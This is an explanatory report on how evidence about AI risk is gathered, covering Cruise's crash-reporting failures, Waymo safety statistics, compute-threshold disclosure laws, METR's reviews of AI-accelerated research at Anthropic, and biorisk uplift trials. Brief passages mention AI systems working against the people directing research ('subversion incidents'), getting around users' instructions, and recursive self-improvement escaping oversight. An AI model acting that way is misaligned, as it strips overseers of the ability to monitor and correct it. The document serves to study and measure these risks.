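On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise briefed regulators the next day. More than 100 employees had already heard about the dragging, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Staff planned to play a video of the whole accident and let it "speak for itself", so they did not mention the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, internet problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Meanwhile, Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their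 car for the initial collision.

The written reports were incomplete too. Cruise left the dragging out of its one-day report to NHTSA, which was supposed to include details of what happened after the crash. It gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but did not correct the omission in its ten-day report. The DMV, which said it learned about the dragging from another government agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Newsday reported that Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars.

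In September 2024 NHTSA announced that Cruise would pay a $1.5 million penalty to settle the case over its incomplete reports. Cruise had by then reviewed its earlier filings and amended four that lacked necessary details about what its system had done, according to NHTSA's order. In November Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

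Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for Cruise and GM, concluded in January that the evidence did not show an intention to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of submitting a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The firm had not interviewed any regulators. Smith (2024), a specialist in the law of automated driving, pointed out that the firm's report covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but omitted GM's.

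This omission was discovered quickly because the crash happened on a city street, there was a video, and several agencies were asking about it. The four amended reports are more worrying because the gaps seem to have been found only through the company's own review. If an AI company has an accident inside its own computer systems, there may be no outside witnesses.

### Crashes without miles

Even complete reports could not have shown whether the cars were safer than human drivers, because NHTSA collects crash reports but not the number of miles driven. If one company has 100 crashes in 50 million miles and another has 20 in 2 million, the first has five times as many crashes but only a fifth of the crash rate. NHTSA's figures would make the first company look worse, even though it is safer. When the national count rose, critics could blame the technology and supporters could reply that there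 were more cars on the road, and nobody could tell from the federal data who was right.

NHTSA describes the order as a way to find defects early, not to compare technologies. It has had some success at this, because reports about Level 2 systems have informed numerous investigations. Total mileage is probably one of the easiest figures for a driverless taxi operator to supply, and the agency made Cruise report its mileage under the 2024 settlement, according to Tesla North's *NHTSA Slaps $1.5 Million Fine on Cruise for Crash Reporting Failure* (2024).

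Data on human drivers are also incomplete. Self-driving companies have to report many minor scrapes, while NHTSA estimates that people do not report 60% of crashes that damage property and 32% of those that injure someone to the police. Comparing the raw numbers would therefore make self-driving cars look worse relative to human drivers than they are.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo voluntarily publishes the missing figure, its mileage. It divides the number of crashes it has to report to NHTSA by the miles its cars have driven with no human at the wheel. It compares this rate with the rate of police-reported crashes in the same areas, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. By the end of June 2026, it had covered 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

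| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals in the last column come from applying a standard formula for counts of rare events to the number of crashes implied by Waymo's figures. They treat the human rates as exactly known. The range for serious injuries is the widest because Waymo had only about three such crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. Even so, the estimate has been fairly stable. It was 92% in Waymo's analysis of 170 million miles and 94% in its June analysis of 220 million miles (Waymo 2026).

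The advantage varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes that caused injuries.

Waymo's own researchers did this work, which is a reason for caution, but they published their methods and earlier results in a peer-reviewed journal, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found a similar pattern in insurance claims, which do not depend on police reports. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

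Hawkins reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Waymo acknowledges that the comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, covers cities with little snow and ignores the time of day. The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

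Some of Waymo's choices affect the size of the result. It raises the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police, using a national estimate that may not fit these cities. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. Waymo also classifies a possible serious injury as "unknown" if it cannot get the police report in time. If three such cases turned out to be serious, the 95% reduction would become 90%. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police data on human drivers also exclude such crashes.

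None of these problems looks large enough to explain a fivefold difference in injuries. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on city streets in these five areas. This evidence shows little about other companies, since a company with poor results could choose not to publish its mileage.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so death rates take far longer to measure. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013.

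If the true death rate is *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*rn*). When that chance is only 5%, a record with no deaths would be surprising, so statisticians can rule out any rate of *r* or higher with 95% confidence. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, this happens when *rn* is about 3:

highest plausible rate after *n* miles without a death ≈ 3/*n*

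Self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without killing anyone to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries would take 3.9 million miles, which the fleet could drive in two months.

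That distance assumes no deaths. It rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that detecting a death rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of success, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the estimates in billions rely on a normal approximation (a bell curve), which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. For cars safe enough to cut deaths by 80%, for example, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives 177 million miles, which cannot be right, because even a perfect record would have to cover 275 million. The objection does not affect the 275 million figure, which Kalra and Paddock calculated differently.

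Waymo has now driven almost that far. But the figure holds only if nobody has died, and it is based on a national average for all roads, while Waymo drives mostly in cities. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a separate test of deaths. If its cars really have 80% fewer deaths than the 2013 average, they would have a nearly 90% chance of demonstrating it by 578 million miles. At their spring 2026 pace of about 4 million miles a week, they would reach that distance around the end of 2027.

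The reporting rules took years to inform the debate, and faster paperwork would have made little difference, because evidence could accumulate only as fast as companies put cars on the road. Kalra and Paddock wrote in 2016 that the Google fleet that later became Waymo had driven 1.3 million miles, too few for any conclusion about injuries. In 2024, three years after the federal order, Waymo's researchers reported a far lower injury rate than that of human drivers over 7.1 million driverless miles. An answer on deaths will probably take more than six years from the order. The public had to share the risk while researchers measured it, which is easier to accept when an accident can harm only a few people.

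### Hazards with no track record

The same calculation puts only weak limits on the risk of catastrophes that have never happened. Suppose people have used powerful AI for four years without an existential catastrophe. The 3/*n* shortcut is inaccurate for so few years, but the exact formula shows that this record rules out only an annual risk above 53%. Ruling out a risk above 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. The concerned forecasters' 25% chance by 2100, spread evenly over the period, is a little under 0.4% a year, and rejecting that would take about 800 such years. Both camps expect the next few years to pass without an existential catastrophe, so neither should change its mind much if that happens.

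Counting conversations or tasks instead of years would give a tiny risk per use, but it would not solve the problem, because the calculation assumes that future use will be like past use. That assumption is roughly true of a taxi service, although Waymo's totals already combine many versions of its software. It is much less plausible for AI in general, because the camps disagree mainly about future systems with abilities that today's systems lack.

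Road safety researchers can partly make up for the small number of deaths by studying injuries, which they have good reason to think are related to deaths. They can also simulate crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers involved with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Both methods depend on decades of records of how people die on the roads. Nobody has similar records for AI catastrophes, or knows how many minor incidents to expect for each major one.

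A single incident can still be informative if investigators find out how it happened. Cruise's crash was the first in more than five million miles in which one of its cars injured a pedestrian. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have had one or two such crashes over that distance, so the crash was not evidence that Cruise's cars were worse than people on average. But it did reveal that a Cruise car could run someone over and then drive on without detecting them. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses to find faults in the same way. Incident reports on general-purpose AI could also reveal faults, but only if they describe what happened. NHTSA lets car companies ask to keep that description secret.

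## Disclosure of computing power, test results and internal AI use

In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 required AI developers to report on their most powerful models before anything had gone wrong, whereas car companies file their reports after a crash. The order identified those models by their *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

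### Reporting by computing power

The order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold was 10²³. These models are usually much smaller, and officials worried that one could help someone design a pathogen.

Developers had to tell the Department of Commerce what training they were doing or planning, who held the model's weights, and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of *red-team* tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. The order did not require these tests, so a company that tested less had less to report. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

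In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly and extended them to activities planned for the next six months. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Act then presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", which brings further duties, unless the developer persuades the Commission otherwise.

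### What compute figures can settle

Figures on computing power are most relevant to the dispute about the pace of progress. A shortage of chips, electricity or money would slow AI progress if it comes mainly from training with ever more computing power, but would matter less if it comes from better methods or if AI systems are speeding up the research. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason step by step. But test scores alone can't show how much of the speed-up came from larger training runs.

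Inside information can help explain why a company's AI progress has sped up. METR, the testing organisation named in the 2023 forecasters' best question, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), METR could "confidently" rule out growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's faster progress. Compute data helped by eliminating a rival explanation, as land-use records did for the acidified lakes.

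Compute figures also show who can build frontier models. If only a handful of companies can afford the largest training runs, a regulator has few to watch, and restrictions on them cover most of the frontier. The same restrictions leave more gaps when dozens of companies, including some abroad, can afford those runs.

Compute figures reveal little about whether a model is dangerous. Two models trained with the same number of operations can differ in the information they can give about viruses, how well they resist misuse, and whether they try to get around their users' instructions. Participants in the 2023 study seem to have agreed, since their question about a sudden fall in the compute needed for a leading result was expected to narrow the disagreement much less than their question about dangerous capabilities.

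A single total for each model also hides how a company divides its computing power. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because they might have critical hacking abilities. *Research acceleration*, a report OpenAI published that September, shows that the computing power for Astra-class work then fell by 59.2% within a week, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%. The rise made up for about 85% of the fall, which implies that the total dropped by only about 2%. If a government slowed work on one model, the company might therefore simply move on to others, and the government would need figures on internal use to notice.

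### How much compulsory reports add

Outsiders can already estimate a good deal. Epoch AI and others work out a model's training compute from what the developer publishes, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. These estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or more, but that hardly matters for a model far above or below a threshold. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, think outsiders could also use public sources to estimate how companies divide their computing power and how many researchers they employ. (R&D is research and development.)

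Compulsory reports would add the most information on subjects where nothing is public, such as models a company uses internally, training runs it is planning, and experiments that never lead to a product. Better estimates for models already on sale would probably change few minds. Advance notice is more useful because it gives a government time to arrange tests before a release, but it only helps if someone has the authority and staff to run them.

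Fixed thresholds also go out of date. As chips get cheaper, more companies can pass the threshold, including some that are no longer near the frontier. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the operations needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ three years later and 6 × 10²⁴ after four, which is below even the European threshold. A regulator could then be collecting paperwork on harmless models while missing a smaller one with the abilities that originally worried officials.

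Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advise governments to plan for changing both the numbers and the measure. The European Commission can amend its threshold without new legislation. California's procedure is slower. An earlier draft of its law would have let the attorney general make rules, but under the final version the state's Department of Technology can only make recommendations to the legislature, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The biologists' experience with NIH suggests that having no quick way to change a threshold can matter as much as choosing the first number badly.

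### California's evidence-generating law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety procedures before training, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that SB 53 leaves out all of these requirements. SB 53 also draws heavily on the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which Newsom commissioned after the veto and which recommended "trust but verify".

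SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a *framework* that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, what results would lead it to add safeguards, and how it protects its model weights. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a *transparency report* that summarises its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

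The duty to disclose internal AI use addresses a gap in laws that apply only once a model is on sale. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that companies use new models for their own research before the public gets them, and that some serious recent incidents involved such models. The summaries of internal risks go to the state, though, so they can inform officials without helping a sceptical outsider.

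The law defines catastrophic risk much more broadly than the forecasters did, counting any single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The damage threshold, which The New Republic also reports, is a hundredth of the one in the survey by Saeri and colleagues. A company could therefore report a substantial catastrophic risk without giving a sceptic reason to change their estimate of the probability of extinction. The lower threshold does make the reports more informative about harms that are likely enough to study.

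Supporters defend the law mainly as a source of information. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, call it a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures", and Brookings, a think tank, says later policy will need the information that disclosure provides. Ziosi and 12 co-authors (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence behind them so that government bodies can check the companies' claims.

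SB 53 is weak on verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the law gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI campaigns for stronger rules, but its description fits the law well. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, but no state inspector routinely examines a model or the records behind a report. Ziosi likewise concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

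Independent checkers may be hard to find, because few people understand frontier models well enough to check a company's work, and the companies want to hire them. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the companies' summaries, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves are not evidence that any of them slanted the report in anyone's favor.

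### Where testing is compulsory

SB 53 requires developers to follow their own published frameworks but does not specify any tests. A company breaks the law if it skips a test it promised to run, but not if it never promised that test. Companies may change their frameworks as long as they publish and justify the new version within 30 days. A company could therefore relax a standard that its next model would fail, but it would have to disclose the change.

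The EU goes further by requiring developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks they find. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Developers who sign it agree to send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report before they release a model and, in most cases, to involve independent outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign when the code came out. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

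New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law. It requires developers to publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or substantially changed model, and to justify changes to their frameworks within 30 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and describes them all as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

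| Rule | Does it require tests? | Who sees the results? | Who may check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (revoked in 2025) | No, only the results of tests that companies ran | The federal government | The Department of Commerce |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes | Mainly the AI Office | The AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate a model itself |
| California's SB 53 | Only those a company's own framework promises | The public, in summary; the state, for internal use | The attorney general, after a suspected violation |
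| New York's RAISE Act | Only those a company's own framework promises | The public, in summary | State regulators and the attorney general |

European law requires testing, but the fullest results go to an office that mostly keeps them confidential. The American state laws make more information public but let companies decide what to test. To narrow their disagreement, a sceptic who doubts a worrying result and a concerned researcher who doubts a reassuring one both need to know how the testers ran the test and what else they tried, but neither set of rules reliably provides this information.

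Congress may replace the state laws. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and barring states from adding their own (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The draft Great American AI Act, from a Republican and a Democratic member of the House, also follows the state laws closely, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A single national law would make the reports easier to compare, but there would no longer be differences between states to learn from, and any weakness in checking would apply nationwide.

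### How good the disclosures have been

METR has reviewed two of Anthropic's published risk reports. Both reviews covered the part about *automated R&D*, the use of AI to develop better AI.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff about what its models could do. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all the research itself. METR recommended a larger sample, different wording and more finely graded answers. These are ordinary flaws in a survey, and an outside reader could find them because Anthropic had published enough detail.

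The problem with the August report was harder to see from outside. Chan and Huamani report that METR compared it with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says it is plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report would have been about right on the level of risk but wrong about where it was heading, which is what the camps argue about.

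METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot fully see why METR reached its conclusions. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. This may well be a good reason, because evidence that AI research is speeding up will often include details of how, which competitors would want. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so that readers know where they are taking its word.

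Anthropic also invited the review. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it free access to their models. A developer with worse figures could have declined to be reviewed.

### Measuring how far AI does AI research

Automated R&D matters to both camps because it could change the pace of AI progress. If AI speeds up AI research, that research could produce better AI, which could speed up research further. This is called *recursive self-improvement*. Many concerned researchers expect it to leave institutions too little time to react, while many sceptics expect bottlenecks, such as the time it takes to run experiments, to hold it back. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk.

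Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far this has gone and whether people can still oversee the work. These are some of them:

| Measure | What it would show | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Whether AI could take over the work, and whether it helps safety research as much as other research | Companies |
| Staff surveys | How much faster researchers think AI makes them | Companies, using surveys that outsiders design |
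| Researchers' use of time | Which tasks people still do themselves | Companies |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How much control people have handed over | Companies, with confidential reports to government |
| Subversion incidents | How often AI works against the people directing the research | Companies, with confidential reports to government |
| Division of computing power | How much goes to research and how much to other uses | Companies, governments, and outsiders as an estimate |
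| Capital share of research spending | Whether money is moving from staff to machines | Companies, with confidential reports to government |

No single measure is reliable, so Chan and colleagues recommend interpreting them together. For example, if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated work, the combination would be more worrying than either figure alone. They suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. But there are so few frontier developers that even a total reveals some information, because each company can subtract its own figure to find the combined figure for the others.

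Some companies already publish such figures. OpenAI says that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at list prices, and that its research organisation was getting 3.1 working days of effort from AI agents for every day of human work. The agents did little high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once on over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result.

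These figures can make AI's effect on research speed look larger than it is. Suppose that writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole job then takes 55% as long as before, so the researcher is only 1.8 times as fast, even if AI writes nearly all the code. The rest of the work limits the overall speedup. OpenAI makes the same point and adds that its researchers ran more experiments partly because they had more computing power.

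Surveys have a different problem, which is that respondents may overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) describes earlier research in which people overestimated AI's effect on how long their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. The Decoder reported that when Anthropic asked 130 employees in 2026, the median answer was that AI made them four times as productive. METR still recommends surveys because they are cheap and can cover questions that tests cannot. They are probably better at showing whether the effect is growing than how large it is, provided that people exaggerate by about the same amount each time.

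### The 2026 estimate for Anthropic

METR estimated how quickly Anthropic's models were improving rather than relying on self-reports. It concluded that they had made about as much progress on benchmarks in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

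Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR warned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.

Doubling the pace of AI progress may require a much larger change in how fast researchers work, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. AI improves through more training compute and better methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Progress in methods depends on both researchers' labour and the computing power for their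 experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, in which case tripling the rate of that progress through labour alone takes nine times (three squared) as much labour.

The same steps apply to the rest of METR's range. The table assumes that compute and methods previously contributed equally to progress and that AI caused the entire acceleration.

| Overall pace, compared with before | Required pace of better methods | Required speed-up of researchers' labour |
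|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

So the same published evidence could mean that AI is a useful assistant or that it does the work of a vastly larger staff. Cotra settles on a speed-up of about ten, partly because new ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. The answer also depends on how much labour is assumed to contribute to progress in methods. If its share were 70% instead of half, tripling that progress would take a speed-up of only 4.8.

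This uncertainty already affects a decision. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, where AI is plausibly the reason. In its filing to go public, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. The threshold falls well inside METR's range, so the choice of benchmark analysis could determine whether Anthropic is judged to have crossed it. Agreeing on the analysis in advance, as the British crop scientists did, would have avoided this problem.

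People with very different views took the result seriously. Cotra called it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Mowshowitz, a commentator who fears that rapid self-improvement would probably kill everyone, wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the result had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. Lorica, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe "on the low side" and is wary of new regulation, also found the central result significant. Their estimates of the danger did not necessarily move closer. Someone who believes society absorbs new technology slowly can accept that Anthropic's research has doubled in speed and still expect decades of gradual change outside the laboratory.

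### Proposals for compulsory figures

OpenAI says it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that developers report on automated R&D to the federal government every quarter and whenever something important changes. The government would keep the filings confidential, publish an annual summary, and license private verifiers to check that companies comply.

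Any such law needs to define self-improvement. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether the term covers an agent that improves the software used to train a model, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. This is a serious objection to a ban, which has to specify exactly what it forbids, but a less serious one to a reporting rule, which can require several figures and leave the debate over what counts as self-improvement until later.

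Bodkin and colleagues object that OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures without saying what levels would make them slow down, and that no figure shows whether staff understand the work they approve. They propose *comprehension audits*, in which an independent auditor picks a piece of research and has the people responsible explain it without AI help. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. If a tenth of projects would fail an audit, a pilot of 22 audits would have a 90% chance of catching at least one failure. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 of the company's, which is little for a frontier developer. Nobody has tried the method yet, and a run of passes could mean either that staff understand their work or that the audit is too easy.

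Regular figures would be more useful than another single estimate. If the concerned camp is right, the acceleration should compound, with each year's speed-up larger than the last. If bottlenecks dominate, the pace should level off. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but one measurement cannot distinguish a one-time increase from the start of compounding acceleration. Quarterly reports using the same method could begin to do so within a year or two, if the change is large enough to detect despite a range as wide as 1.1 to 2.9.

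## Experiments on whether AI raises biological risk

Researchers have tested few claims about AI risk as directly as the claim that AI could help someone cause an epidemic. Because this claim is about people misusing AI, experts can investigate it even if they disagree about whether AI will ever have goals of its own. They need to measure *uplift*, or how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other tools, such as internet search.

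The tests range from written exams for AI models to trials in which beginners work in a real laboratory. So far the laboratory results have been more reassuring than the exam results. But laboratory trials are slow, so newer models are usually on sale before the results appear.

### Exams for AI models

*Benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, provide the cheapest evidence. The best known in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its 279 questions about practical laboratory problems. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. A random guess would be right one time in 16 on a question with four statements, and one time in 1,024 on a question with ten.

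*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports an average expert score of 22%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet, but not AI or colleagues. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026). The test cost an estimated $0.4 million to create, and developers can rerun it on every new model.

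A high score shows that a model knows a lot about virology, but not that someone could use it to make a weapon. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a new model's test results, points out that the questions leave out explicitly hazardous material and do not measure the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

Models do worse when they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. The agents received the evidence available at the time, and their choices were graded against what the laboratory had decided. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 41% of the grading criteria (95% interval 34% to 48%). This score may slightly understate its judgment, because a laboratory's decision is not always the only sensible one.

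### Uplift at a computer

To measure uplift, researchers need a comparison group that works without AI. Early studies of this kind were small. The RAND Corporation had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. It found no significant difference in how workable the plans were, but the models dated from summer 2023. Other studies had only eight to ten participants, so one unusually capable person could change the result. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) fairly described the research then as new, and often speculative or limited in its methods.

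Zhang and colleagues ran a larger study with 57 novices and eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that is an odds ratio, and accuracy with AI was about 3.4 times as high as without it. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI, higher than the experts' score, and 5% without it.

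AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, in which novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. Everyone was given the scientific paper describing the method, so they had to interpret it but not find it. Zhang and colleagues think this left AI less room to help. An accidental omission from the instructions also makes the result less reliable.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's test of one of its own models before release. Over one or two days, 527 people with little training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. Material uplift appeared only in the radiological part of the test, and not among the 139 participants in the biological part. Amazon added safeguards and repeated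 the test before releasing the model more widely. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are only expert guesses about what would have worked.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The most realistic public test so far is a trial that Active Site, a non-profit, ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., February 2026) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet, and the 77 in the other could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

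Every participant had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them no technical help, and assessors did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

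Other measures slightly favoured AI. The AI group did better at keeping human cells alive, by 69% to 55%, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

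Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 19% of people without AI and 40% of those with it would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were much lower, which made any difference hard to detect. Suppose three independent tasks each have a 40% success rate, so that 6.4% of people complete all three. If AI raised each rate to 50%, 12.5% would complete all three, which is about twice the odds. In groups of 77, that is roughly ten people instead of five, a difference that could easily be luck. They calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

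The trial had a 64% chance of showing no significant difference if AI doubled the odds, and about a 95% chance if AI had no effect. That result is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely if AI is useless as if it doubles the odds. The AI group's slightly lower score is a little more informative, but the trial is much better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one.

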